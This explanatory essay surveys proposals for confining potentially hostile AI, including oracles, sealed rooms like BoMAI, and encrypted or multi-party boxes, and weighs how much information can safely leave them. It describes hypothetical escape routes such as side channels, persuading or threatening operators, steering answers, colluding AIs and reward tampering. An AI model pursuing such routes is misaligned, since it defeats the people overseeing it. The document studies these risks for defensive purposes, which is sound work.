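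People learn much less from a 0 than from a 1. The theorem may be false, it may have no proof, the AI may not be clever enough to prove it, or the AI may have a proof and be withholding it. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* describes an idealised computer program that runs forever if a certain stronger theory is consistent, but the usual version of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory cannot prove that it runs forever. If Alice asked about that program, even the most capable AI could not earn a 1.

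### How useless the oracle is

Bob means that the oracle is useless for saving the world. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has a proof. She thinks the oracle could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years, and Bob accepts that some fields would be decades ahead. But he thinks his own field, AI safety as practised at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would be perhaps a week or a month ahead, because most of the work there is thinking up theorems rather than proving them. If Alice let the AI suggest theorems, it would have a rich output channel again and might slip a hidden trick into the design of a future AI.

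Bob's estimate is an insider's impression of one small field in the 2010s, so it isn't strong evidence about every use people might find. His objections to the looser boxes vary in strength. He never explains how the AI would get a signal through three layers of simulation, and moves on to the human readers instead. His objection to the question about policies is much stronger, because it requires only that the AI have bad goals and give an answer nobody can check, not that it find a side channel or be persuasive.

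Arbital concludes from the dialogue that anyone who proposes a restricted AI should state exactly how they would use it, because the details often show that the plan is either not very safe or not very useful. This is a more modest claim than "boxing is useless", and it is good advice even for people who reject Bob's verdict on the oracle.

### Chalmers's leakproof singularity

The philosopher David Chalmers reached a similar conclusion with a much shorter argument. He was writing about the singularity, a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of AIs designs a more intelligent one. In a 2009 talk he argued that AI would most plausibly develop through simulated evolution in a virtual world, and that this was also the safest route, according to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's report. By the time he published *The singularity* (2010) he was less confident. He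 described an ideal in which AIs develop inside a virtual world while people watch, and the laws of that world prevent any action inside it from opening a way out. He then concluded that a truly leakproof singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless". His reasoning runs as follows:

1. An AI is useful or interesting to people only if it has some effect on them.
2. At a minimum, they must be able to observe it.
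3. When they observe it, information passes from its world into theirs.
4. Therefore, an AI that leaks no information can do nothing for them.

This is valid, and nearly true by definition. It shows that some information has to come out, but not that the information is enough for the AI to escape. A live view of the virtual world and a single 1 from Alice's verifier both let information out, but they give the AI very different opportunities.

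Chalmers argues that a leak could lead to an escape because people control the exit. An AI that can talk to them could promise to cure diseases or end poverty if they let it out. An AI that can't talk but has read human texts could model its observers and behave in whatever way would get them to open the exit. He therefore wants to stop information leaking in as well. People should not communicate with the AIs or give them information about humans, and should remove quirks from the virtual world that hint at its designers. Even then, he thinks, a superintelligence might find hints that the designers had missed, or plan its escape based only on the possibility that it had designers.

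Chalmers uses the argument from escape here. If an AI could get out without ever talking to anyone, it could also get out of a similar box with a chat window. But his case depends on people watching the AI and deciding whether to release it, so it applies less well to the provability oracle, where nobody watches and a program decides what comes out. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a later response to critics, he wrote that observed simulations carry the greatest danger of leakage. He thought superintelligent beings might face little danger if they ran millions of simulations unobserved and gathered statistics at the end. The statistics would still be an output, but a narrow one.

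Chalmers still saw value in confining AIs to virtual worlds. He thought confinement might be hopeless against a superintelligence but had better prospects with the early stages of AI, and that it was almost certainly safer than giving an AI a physical body. He also expected people to loosen the confinement gradually if the AIs turned out to be benign. Yampolskiy would never release the AI. Chalmers doubted that policy because someone will probably produce an unconfined AI eventually, and it would be better if the first one were benign.

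### Assuming perfect walls

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Paul Christiano, later an AI alignment researcher, used an extreme box to separate the problem of containing a hostile AI from the problem of checking what it produces. He imagined asking a hostile AI to design a friendly one. Encryption would keep the hostile AI from affecting anything outside while it ran, and a program would test its design before letting anything out. When a reader objected that the designers were bound to miss something, Christiano answered that the weak point was "the friendliness test, not the quarantine". Another reader also doubted the test. He thought that proving the safety of an AI built by a hostile superintelligence would take much stronger methods than the ones he had in mind for an AI built by well-meaning people.

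If a perfectly isolated AI still does harm, the harm must come through an output that its operators have allowed, so better isolation can't prevent it. Lampson drew much the same distinction between leaks and bad work. But assuming perfect isolation doesn't show that anyone can achieve it, or whether leaks or allowed outputs are the worse problem in practice. An operator with a leaky sandbox and a harmless question should probably fix the sandbox first.

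Christiano also pointed out that an allowed output is risky when a problem has several correct answers, because the AI can influence people by choosing among them. If a problem has one correct answer and a program can verify it, the AI can only give that answer or fail to give it.

### What narrow outputs could still be worth

Mathematicians already get some value from proofs that AI helps them find. UCSB Computer Science's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* (2026) reports that two groups, both with help from AI, separately proved the same open result in cryptography. Neither paper had been peer reviewed, but two other researchers found the results convincing. One of them, Broadbent, worried about graduate students because she would normally assign them this kind of work.

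The oracle would destroy those proofs, which people could otherwise read. This would lose much of their value, because mathematicians often learn more from a proof than from knowing that the theorem is true. A commenter on one of Christiano's posts gave the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof also made major progress on a deeper conjecture.

That post, Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), proposed a way to recover a whole proof from one-bit answers. The operators ask an AI for a proof one symbol long. A filter checks the output and reports only "yes" or "no", always after the same interval. They then ask a new AI for a proof two symbols long, and so on until the filter reports a "yes". Next they ask for a proof of that length beginning with 0, then one beginning with 1, and build up the proof symbol by symbol. The result is the shortest proof the AIs could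 find, or the alphabetically first if several are equally short. If every AI does its best, none of them chooses which proof people will read.

This takes about two questions per bit, but Christiano described a shortcut that needs only about 80 questions for a proof of length one trillion. The operators first find the length in about 40 questions by repeatedly halving the range, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. They then add random conditions, each ruling out about half of the remaining proofs, and use a similar search to find how many conditions leave only one. In the last round, the filter lets through the whole of the only proof that can pass.

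Christiano called the results "incredibly powerful". The same method works for any problem whose solutions a program can check. Commenters on Arbital's dialogue noted that the provability oracle is roughly equivalent to a good SAT solver, a program that finds out whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a set of logical conditions. Engineers can express many design and scheduling problems in this form.

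The method's weakness is that its filter can catch a false "yes" but not a false "no". Christiano planned to reward an AI for every "yes" and destroy it for every "no", so that it would always produce a proof if it could. In the comments on his post, Yudkowsky objected that separate AIs could coordinate without contact by predicting each other's choices. Some might then accept destruction so that the group could steer the answer. Another commenter, jimrandomh, replied that AIs which cared above all about avoiding punishment would gain nothing from this, though he thought real AIs were very unlikely to have such convenient preferences. Christiano defended the scheme for a while, then added a note that it "doesn't work at all". He had never recommended boxing, but he thought that working through the difficulties rigorously was a good first step towards designing AIs that are fundamentally safe.

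*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a reply from 2022 to the charge of uselessness, replaces the rewards and punishments with interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a simple verifier puts a series of partly random questions to a powerful but untrusted prover, and a false claim will almost certainly fail one of them. Computer scientists have shown that such an exchange can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take an extremely long time. One such question is whether a shorter proof exists, so the AI would have to prove a "no" as well as a "yes". The post rates several possible uses:

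| Use | Is it possible? | Would it be pivotal? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems, and designing software or hardware to a specification | Pretty clearly | Probably not |
| Designing more powerful AI components | Probably | No |
| Finding AI designs that people can interpret | Unclear | Maybe |
| Designing nanotechnology | Unclear | Clearly |

These ratings partly support Bob, because the uses most likely to work would not be pivotal. The difficulty is that, to get a design for nanotechnology, people would first have to describe mathematically what the device should do, and it isn't clear that they can.

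An AI in this box could still steer its owners towards a plan that suited it by answering some questions and refusing to answer others. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* treats this as a potentially fatal obstacle. The owners could commit in advance to the questions they would ask after each possible reply, but they would then need a complete plan before they had learned anything from the AI.

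The physicist Max Tegmark would allow a richer output. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that advanced AI will soon make it feasible to build systems that provably meet requirements set by people. Tegmark and Omohundro consider this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed that people stop assuming they will deploy powerful neural networks directly. If a scientist discovered a new algorithm for flying a rocket, he said, we would ask for the code and verify it rather than put the scientist at the controls.

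Verified code can do far more than a single bit, and people could run it without running the AI that wrote it. But many different programs can meet the same specification, so the AI again chooses which one to produce. Christiano warned that a program that correctly predicted the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI. It would pass verification unless the specification ruled that out, so the people who write the specification have to anticipate every kind of harm that matters.

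## Two extreme designs: the sealed room and the encrypted computer

Most designs for extreme boxes are only a sentence or two long, so nobody can say where they would leak. Two have enough detail to criticise. One is a room with vacuum in its walls, where a person works alone with an AI. The other is Christiano's cryptographic box, which runs an AI in encrypted form. Christiano used it to set aside the problem of isolation, but he also argued that it would isolate an AI.

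### An AI that cares only about the current session

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed the sealed room for a reinforcement learning AI, which learns which actions earn a numerical reward. Its operators give a high reward for good work, but a very capable AI of this kind might do better by taking control of the reward. If it could take over the world and stop people from interfering, it could give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its existence. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) add in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that no designer can close every loophole in how such an AI gets its reward. They therefore tried to remove its reason for seeking power outside the room.

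The AI in the sealed-room design is called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. An operator enters the room and starts a session, called an episode, and the door locks. For a fixed number of turns, the AI prints text on a screen and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to leave early, but the episode then ends before the door opens, and the AI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining turn.

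BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode. The argument for its safety has four steps:

1. The AI cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room.
2. The operator cannot leave until the episode ends.
3. By then, the AI has received all the reward it was trying to get.
4. Therefore, nothing it causes outside the room can increase that reward.

Suppose the AI thinks of a way to talk the operator into giving it an internet connection the next morning. The connection would come too late to affect the only rewards that count, so the AI would gain nothing by asking for it, even if it understood the outside world perfectly.

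The room therefore has to hold only until the episode ends, whereas most boxes have to hold for as long as the AI is running. A leak during the episode would help the AI only if it worked in both directions. If the AI got a radio signal out, it would gain nothing unless something came back and raised its reward before the door opened.

### Glass, vacuum and concrete

In the sealed room, the operator sits in a glass box. Around it are a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that blocks radio waves. The computer is in the inner wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen through the glass but cannot touch the machine. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If sensors detect a rise in pressure in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation,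 including the operator. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much less dangerous than a coal miner's or an astronaut's. They think a nation or a large company could easily afford the room.

Cohen added in an online discussion that the power supply would also be in the inner concrete wall, and that the builders could cap the computer's power draw to limit how much noise it could make. The room would have no cooling, except perhaps some ice on the floor.

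The vacuums stop sound, but vibrations can still travel through the solid support that holds up the glass box. Cohen and colleagues regard this as the greatest difficulty. They suggest a support with one section that cancels vibrations and another that adds enough random noise to mask whatever remains. A person can produce only a limited amount of energy during an episode, so the builders need to handle only a limited range of frequencies. The researchers also considered neutrinos, which pass through almost everything. In theory, an operator could signal by moving around and blocking them, but a typical person blocks only one every few years.

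They conclude that builders could keep the information an operator sends out during an episode below any chosen limit. This depends on three assumptions:

- Information can cross space only through waves in matter, pieces of matter, light or gravitational waves.
- The operator cannot start a nuclear reaction using only a body and clothes.
- The operator cannot control the emission of any particles with mass that pass through glass.

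### The unknown-physics objection

One participant in the discussion praised the engineering but would not trust the room to hold a superintelligence. He pointed out that the computer and its power supply could act as transmitters, as could the operator's body. In response, Cohen pointed to the power cap, the second vacuum and the Faraday cage.

The critic's other objection is harder to answer. People can prove that something is physically impossible only according to a particular theory of physics. This limitation hardly ever matters, but a superintelligence might well understand physics better than we do. It might find that an Alcubierre drive, a speculative device for travelling faster than light, is possible and use one to escape.

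Cohen replied that we can still estimate how likely the physical assumption is. The assumption is that, under the true laws of physics, an isolated person or computer with limited energy and power can send information only in the ways on the list. He considered this extremely likely for reasonable limits on energy and power, so a proof that depends on it is still useful.

This is a good reply under the risk-based standard of adequacy, but it gives up the absolute standard. If we are 99.9% sure of the assumption, unknown physics adds at most 0.001 to the chance of escape. A company might accept that risk if an escape would only cost it money, but if an escape would kill everyone, nobody can be sure enough about undiscovered physics. The energy limits still help Cohen's case, since physicists have studied matter at everyday energies very thoroughly.

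The critic also argued, in the room's favour, that a box need not be secure if the AI has no incentive to leave it. BoMAI seems to have no such incentive as long as manipulating the operator is easier than breaking out. The walls therefore only have to make breaking out a worse way of getting reward than manipulating the operator.

### What the AI has to believe

The four-step argument is about how the room works, but the AI acts on beliefs it has to learn from experience, and Cohen and colleagues found that this leaves a gap. The computer stores each reward in a memory cell, and the AI might come to believe that its true reward is the number in the cell rather than the number the operator entered. It could then try to trick the operator into doing something after the episode that leads someone to change the cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit the AI's experience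 equally well.

They solve this by making the AI favour models of the world that use little memory during an episode. A model that tracks the room and the outside world should need more memory than one that tracks only the room. Each model starts with a weight proportional to *β*^*ℓ*, where *ℓ* is the number of memory cells it can use during an episode and *β* is a number between 0 and 1. If *β* is 0.5, ten extra cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of 1,024. Cohen and colleagues prove that as *β* approaches 0, the probability that the AI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1.

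The proof assumes that sufficiently accurate harmful models need more memory than the true one. The researchers tested a rough version of this assumption on programs that people had written for ten simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole. Programs for larger tasks tended to use more memory, but the researchers do not claim that this settles whether the assumption is true.

The proof also guarantees only what happens eventually, so it doesn't cover the early episodes. Cohen and colleagues expect the AI to learn that opening the door ends its reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. That is plausible, but they admit their argument is informal.

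Nobody can build BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. A company could put a present-day language model in the room, but nobody has shown that such a model pursues only its reward in the current session. Without that evidence, the design gives the company no reason to think the model wouldn't try to get out.

BoMAI could still deceive or threaten the operator. It has an incentive to give convincing answers, even if they are wrong. It might also threaten to cause some disaster outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could leave the room and do nothing. They think deception is tolerable because people can discover a bad answer, learn from it and go back in with better questions. This works if the first bad answer does only limited damage.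 BoMAI has no incentive to make its answers either harmful or harmless to the outside world.

### Computing on data that nobody can read

Christiano's box depends on a kind of encryption that lets a computer work with data it cannot read. The box has no operator inside and needs no vacuum. For a simple example of this encryption, suppose Ann wants Ben to add 3 and 5 without learning either number. She adds 40 to the 3 and 17 to the 5, and gives him 43 and 22. Ben adds them and returns 65. Ann subtracts the 57 she added and gets 8.

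Ann's method works only for addition. Fully homomorphic encryption, or FHE, allows both addition and multiplication, and a computer can do any calculation on encrypted bits by combining the two. Anyone with the public key can encrypt data and compute with it, but only someone with the secret key can read the result. The cryptographer Craig Gentry published the first such scheme in 2009, a year before Christiano's post.

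A computer can run an encrypted program in the same way, since a program is just data for the software that runs it. One commenter on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* doubted this, citing a proof that no general method can disguise every program so that other people can run it without learning how it works. Christiano answered that the proof applies to disguised programs whose output everyone can read, while FHE encrypts the output too.

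The procedure for using the box would be:

1. Encrypt the AI, along with any information it needs.
2. Run it for a couple of hours and keep its encrypted output.
3. Destroy the AI, then check the output with a program that also works on encrypted data.
4. Decrypt one bit, which shows whether the output passed.
5. If it passed, use the output. In Christiano's example it is a friendly AI, which the operators run in encrypted form, decrypting only its message.

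### Why a visible effect would break the encryption

If the encryption is secure, the encrypted AI cannot black out a city. If it could, a spy without the secret key could run an encrypted file and check for a blackout to tell whether the file contained the AI or a harmless program of the same length. Secure encryption makes it impossible to tell the two apart without the key.

The same reasoning applies to any effect that someone could detect with a feasible amount of computing. For every such test:

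|*P*ₐ − *P*ₕ| ≤ *ε*

Here *P*ₐ is the probability that the test gives a positive result while the AI is running, *P*ₕ is the same probability for the harmless program, and *ε* is small enough to ignore. If the two probabilities differed by more than *ε*, the test could be used to attack the encryption.

This argument is attractive because it does not require a complete list of channels, which Lampson doubted anyone could produce. The computer still gives off heat and radio waves, but they reveal only that it is processing random-looking data. Christiano noted that an observer could not even tell whether the AI had given up. The operators therefore cannot monitor it while it runs.

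One commenter thought the AI might search for data that would look like a meaningful message once encrypted. Christiano explained that the encryption mixes in random numbers that the AI never sees, so the AI cannot predict what the encrypted data will look like. Another commenter worried that the AI could create humanlike minds inside the box and torture them until someone released it. Encryption would prevent the AI from communicating this threat but would not protect those minds.

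### The conditions on the proof

The encryption has to be secure. FHE relies on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody has found a fast way to solve these problems or proved that none exists. Such a proof would also settle the open question of P versus NP, by showing that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. One commenter on Christiano's post estimated that, if P does not equal NP, there is about a 75% chance that provably secure homomorphic encryption exists.

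A scheme can be insecure even if the problem it is based on is hard. Olejnik describes a lattice-based construction that uses random noise to hide its secrets. Its rules allowed some kinds of noise that disappeared, and anyone could then usually calculate the secret key from the public one.

The operators also have to keep the secret key away from the AI. They need the key to decrypt the result, and the computer that uses it gives off radiation like any other. Christiano conceded that a sufficiently powerful AI might recover the key from that radiation. In 1943, a researcher at Bell Labs discovered a similar leak when an encryption machine caused spikes on an oscilloscope in another part of the laboratory. The spikes revealed the message even though the machine used a provably unbreakable code.

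People may be a greater danger to the key than radiation. One commenter pointed out that someone might decrypt a rejected answer out of curiosity. Christiano wanted to destroy the original key and keep one that could decrypt only approved outputs. No scheme at the time offered this, but he was confident experts could create one. Fifteen years later, *Does FHE deserve this much attention?*, a post on a forum for blockchain researchers, notes that many FHE systems for blockchains still rely on committees to manage keys and decrypt results. An AI box that relied on such a committee would again have gatekeepers, though the AI could not talk to them.

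The third condition is an automatic check that never approves anything dangerous. It caused the most serious disagreement about the box, although people have argued more about the cost.

### How slow encrypted computing is

In 2010 Christiano guessed that each ordinary processor operation would take about 300 encrypted ones. With the cryptography of the time and dedicated hardware, he thought a program might run "only a couple billion times slower". He would not have been surprised if experts working on the problem reduced the slowdown to a factor of about 100.

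A commenter objected that an encrypted computer has to process all of its memory at every step to avoid revealing which part the program is using. With 500 megabytes of memory, this alone would make the program 500 million times slower. Christiano accepted that ordinary programs would be very slow, but thought that a program written in a more suitable language might eventually run 10 times slower on 20 times as many processors.

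Later estimates are still high. According to Kun (2024), one encrypted logic gate, the simplest step in a computation, takes about a millisecond without special hardware. An ordinary processor completes a whole instruction in about a nanosecond, so encryption makes a program at least a million times slower. The slowdown is often much greater because one instruction takes many gates. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes roughly 150, which makes the encrypted addition about 150 million times slower. An encrypted program also cannot finish early on an easy problem, because that would reveal that the problem was easy.

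*FHE Can't Save Us*, a 2024 post that its author later rewrote, puts the slowdown from fully homomorphic encryption at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times. It argues that better chips cannot solve the problem, because the encryption increases the amount of data and the number of operations on any hardware. Several breakthroughs might reduce the slowdown to between 10 and 100 times.

The post's figures are only a rough guide. It says that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about 9 seconds, compared with nanoseconds normally. That is at least a billion times slower, far outside the post's own range for the slowdown. Its formula also doubles the total computation with each additional sequential step, which doesn't fit Kun's roughly fixed amount of computation per gate.

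Christiano imagined running his AI for "a couple of hours". The table shows how long a two-hour run would take under each estimate.

| Estimate | Slowdown | Time for a two-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's guess for 2010 | 2 billion | 456,000 years |
| Kun, ordinary processor | At least 1 million | At least 228 years |
| *FHE Can't Save Us*, current | 1,000 to 1 million | 83 days to 228 years |
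| *FHE Can't Save Us*, after breakthroughs | 10 to 100 | 20 hours to 8 days |
| Christiano's hope | 100 | 8 days |

The cost would rise too. If it rose in proportion to computing time, GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 run on AISI's hardest cyber range would cost $168,000 at a 1,000-fold slowdown and $168 million at a million-fold slowdown.

*FHE Can't Save Us* argues that companies would not accept even a tenfold increase in cost, since they build AI to deploy it and compete on cost. A commenter on *AI Safety Bounty for Practical Homomorphic Encryption* agrees that a factor of 10 is probably too much, and expects ordinary protection against side channels to cost orders of magnitude less. He also doubts that side-channel attacks will matter much, because widely deployed AIs are likely to cause a lot of trouble before an AI confined so tightly could do anything transformative.

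These objections are convincing for everyday products and for training a large model, the case *FHE Can't Save Us* considers. They are weaker against Christiano's plan to run an existing AI once to answer an extremely valuable question. People might wait 83 days for that answer, but not 228 years.

Even a box that worked would let whoever held the keys decide whether and when to release a superintelligence. *FHE Can't Save Us* says this concentration of power may be as dangerous as a misaligned AI. It suggests dividing the keys and the computation among nations or institutions, but estimates that this would slow the system by a further factor of about 100.

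### Dividing the AI among three computers

An earlier version of that post, *The Pragmatic Side of Cryptographically Boxing AI*, said that cryptographic containment would have to use FHE. In July 2026, *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* proposed replacing FHE with secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate something together without seeing the data. Two groups of cryptographers invented suitable methods in the 1980s.

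Suppose the secret number is 2. Its owner draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 2, such as *y* = 2 + 3*x*, and gives one point on it to each of three computers. At *x* = 1, 2 and 3, the line has the values 5, 8 and 11. Any two points are enough to draw the line and find the secret, but many lines pass through a single point, so one computer alone learns nothing. (Real systems use a finite set of numbers, which makes this exactly true.)

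To add a second secret, 4, the owner uses another line, such as *y* = 4 − *x*, and hands out the values 3, 2 and 1. Each computer adds its two values. The results, 8, 10 and 12, lie on a line that crosses the axis at 6, the sum of the secrets. Multiplication is harder because multiplying two lines produces a curve, so the computers have to exchange masked values to get back to a straight line that crosses the axis at the product. Once they can both add and multiply, the computers can run any program.

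The safety argument is the same as Christiano's. If a dangerous program made one of the computers explode, that computer's owner would learn something about the program, which the mathematics rules out. This version does not rely on any problem being hard to solve, so unlimited computing power would not help an attacker. In a demonstration, the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid of cells, took only about three times as long to run as normal.

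The demonstration is weak evidence about the overhead of running an AI this way. The Game of Life needs only simple logic, while a large model does an enormous number of multiplications, and the computers have to exchange messages for each one. The unprotected version also took about a third of a second per step, which is slow for such a program, so the comparison probably understates the slowdown from the protection. The result differs greatly from the estimate in *FHE Can't Save Us* because that post adds multi-party computation to FHE, while the 2026 proposal replaces FHE with it.

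The new proposal also assumes that all three parties follow the rules and communicate over private links. If two of them compare their data, they can reconstruct the AI. The proof covers only what each computer reveals by itself, so it does not rule out an effect that depends on the combined emissions of two computers. The builders would have to keep the machines well apart and shield them, which brings back some of the physical problems that Christiano's argument avoided. The author's previous proposal, based on quantum computing, relied on a published scheme that was supposed to have perfect secrecy, but the author later found a flaw that let people extract information about the program.

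### The check on the output

Both kinds of encrypted box still need a program that decides what to let out, as Yudkowsky objected in the first comment on Christiano's post. The plan is useful only if people can prove that an AI designed by a hostile superintelligence is friendly, can build that superintelligence, and cannot build a friendly AI directly. Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that all three conditions would hold. His own proof methods were meant to preserve an AI's good intentions as it improved itself, not to vet a hostile designer's work.

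Another commenter argued that people who understood friendliness and intelligence well enough to use the box could probably build a friendly AI themselves. The commenter compared the plan to making space suits for horses, which nobody ever needed because by the time people could reach the Moon, they could also build electric rovers.

Christiano thought it very unlikely that people would be able to build a friendly AI before a hostile one. He added that the boxed AI could write the proof, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. People would only need a formal language for defining friendliness. But he admitted that this might be as hard as the original problem. That admission matters more than the rest of his reply, because a superintelligence that can prove its design meets a definition still cannot be trusted to supply the definition.

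The check also has to be right every time it approves something. A flaw that affected one program in a trillion might never matter with ordinary software, but a hostile AI would look for that program. One commenter suggested using several different checkers. If two checkers each have a 50% chance of containing a flaw that the AI can exploit, and the flaws are independent, there is only a 25% chance that the AI can fool both. Another commenter replied that nobody could be confident that the flaws were independent. If both checkers use the same mistaken definition of friendliness, they can both approve the same unfriendly program, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

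## How much information can safely leave the box

In the slides for *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock defines a container partly as a computing environment with "no unexpected input or output channels". The expected channels stay open because people build a box to use what the AI produces, and no vacuum or encryption can block an output they intend to read. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) start from this problem and assume that the box is perfect, that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, and that at least one output it could give would eventually lead to its release. An AI that wants to get out will choose that output if it can. Its designers can either restrict the possible outputs until none is dangerous or remove the AI's incentive to choose a dangerous one.

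### Questions that people could answer themselves

Yampolskiy restricts both the questions and the answers. In his protocol, the AI answers only what he calls safe questions, which a person could answer without its help. In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer that seem equally likely to work, and each would take about three years to develop and test. If the scientist starts with the wrong one, people still get a cure, but three years later. The scientist therefore asks the AI which to try first, and the AI answers with a single bit.

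A scientist who tossed a coin instead of asking the AI would wait three years half the time and six years the other half, or 4.5 years on average. An honest and perfectly informed AI would cut the wait to three years, and a hostile one could stretch it to six. The AI can therefore save or waste 1.5 years on average, but it can't get an untested drug to patients, because the scientist still does all the testing.

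Yampolskiy would have a group of experts review the questions beforehand. He would let only unintelligent programs interact with the AI directly, and would give those programs no way to release it. Even simple programs can have flaws, however. Suitable questions may also be hard to find where a superintelligence would help most. A scientist who has narrowed the search to two cures has already done much of the work, and an AI that can only choose between them can't suggest a far better third one. The operators would be tempted to allow "neither" as an answer, then a few words of explanation, and so on.

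In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong considers limiting an Oracle to three answers, "yes", "no" and "undetermined". He expects that it would then need considerably longer to manipulate anyone. Letting it give a probability to three significant figures would increase the risk, although people would need fewer follow-up questions. We can compare these formats in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. A yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit and a choice of three carries about 1.6. Three significant figures allow at least 900 values, which is nearly 10 bits.

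### A bound on the worst message

Counting bits lets us limit the harm that even a superintelligence could do with a short message. Suppose people receive a message of *k* bits and believe that it came from the AI. There are *N* = 2^*k* possible messages, and message *i* causes harm with probability *h*ᵢ. If someone secretly replaced the AI with a series of coin tosses, every message would be equally likely, so the probability of harm would be the average:

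*q* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ) / *N*, where the sum covers all *N* messages

None of these probabilities is negative, so the largest cannot exceed their sum, which is *N* × *q*. Therefore:

probability of harm from the worst message ≤ 2^*k* × *q*

The bound holds even if the AI knows things that people do not, such as which message would do the most damage today. In every possible state of the world, the worst message is at most 2^*k* times as likely to cause harm as a random one, so the same limit holds on average. The table shows the bound when a random message has a 1 in a billion chance of causing harm.

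| Length in bits | Possible messages | Upper bound on harm from the worst message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 in a billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 1 in a million |
| 20 | About 1 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 30 | About 1.07 billion | None |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | None |

From 30 bits on, the formula gives a number greater than 1, so it puts no limit on the probability. Forty bits is only five characters of ordinary text. A five-letter word is probably harmless, but the formula is not enough to establish this unless *q* is extremely small. To keep the bound for the worst 40-bit message below 1 in a million, *q* would have to be about 1 in 10¹⁸.

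A single bit can also be dangerous. The bound shows only that acting on a one-bit answer from a hostile AI is at most twice as risky as acting on a coin toss. That is reassuring for Yampolskiy's scientist, who would have tossed a coin without the AI. In Arbital's dialogue, Alice wanted to ask which of two policies would get the world out of danger. If choosing between them at random had a 50% chance of ending in disaster, the bound on the risk of following the AI's answer would be 100%. Yampolskiy's safe questions are therefore safe mainly because a random answer would do little harm, and only partly because the answers are short.

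Nobody can directly measure a *q* as low as 1 in a billion, because even 95% confidence would require about 3 billion random messages in a row that did no harm. With 10 bits, however, people can review all 1,024 possible messages in advance and decide how they would respond to each. They have to imagine that the AI sent the message, because they might ignore a string of random characters but obey it if they thought a superintelligence had written it.

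Armstrong and O'Rourke use a simpler rule. Their "low-bandwidth Oracle" can give only answers from a list that its designers have checked. For more general answers, the designers would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only answers shorter than that. This rule doesn't require a probability, but a serious overestimate of the length would let a dangerous message through.

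### How the bits add up

Ten yes-or-no answers carry as much information as one choice from 1,024 options. If the AI plans its answers together, the operators have to apply the bound to the whole series. At one yes-or-no question a day, and with *q* still at 1 in a billion for the series, the bound would become useless in a month. If each answer can do harm only by itself, the risks add up, so 30 questions at 2 in a billion each come to 60 in a billion.

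Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want the Oracle to care only about the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous in combination. Using a separate Oracle for each answer doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits but need a 10-bit answer, so they ask one Oracle for the first half and another for the second. Each half comes from a list of 32 safe messages, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. Armstrong and O'Rourke see no problem if people can verify and reward the first half before they start the second Oracle. If people can't, the two Oracles might collude, as Yudkowsky feared the AIs in Christiano's scheme would.

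The timing of an answer also adds bits. An AI that can answer "yes" or "no" at any second within an hour has 7,200 distinguishable outputs, or nearly 13 bits. In the example above, this raises the bound from 2 in a billion to about 7 in a million. Fixed reply times, as in Alice's design, remove these extra bits, but an AI that can also fail to answer still has a third possible output. In longer answers, the spelling, layout and order of items can all carry information, so operators who count only the choices they meant to offer will underestimate the total.

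People can also check a sample of the answers. Armstrong suggests giving an Oracle only questions that people could solve with enough time, then thoroughly testing about a thousand of its answers. The testers should pick which answers to test at random after the Oracle has replied, so that it can't behave well only on the tests. If all 1,000 are correct, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of its answers are wrong. This is good evidence against frequent lying, but an AI that told one lie in a million answers would have a 99.9% chance of not being caught.

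### Answers written as if nobody would read them

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design places no limit on the length of an answer. They call it the counterfactual Oracle, and it predicts something that people can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months. In a small fraction of cases, chosen at random, the system hides the prediction from everyone, waits for the true value and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. In all other cases the system shuts the Oracle down with a reward of 0, and only then do people read the prediction. The reward is:

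*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

Here *F* is the true value, *o* is the prediction, and *I* is 1 if the system hides the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. *S* is a scoring rule that gives the best average score to an honest estimate, such as −(*F* − *o*)². The Oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its prediction, so it gains nothing by writing one that would manipulate a reader. Its best policy is to predict what will happen if its prediction stays hidden.

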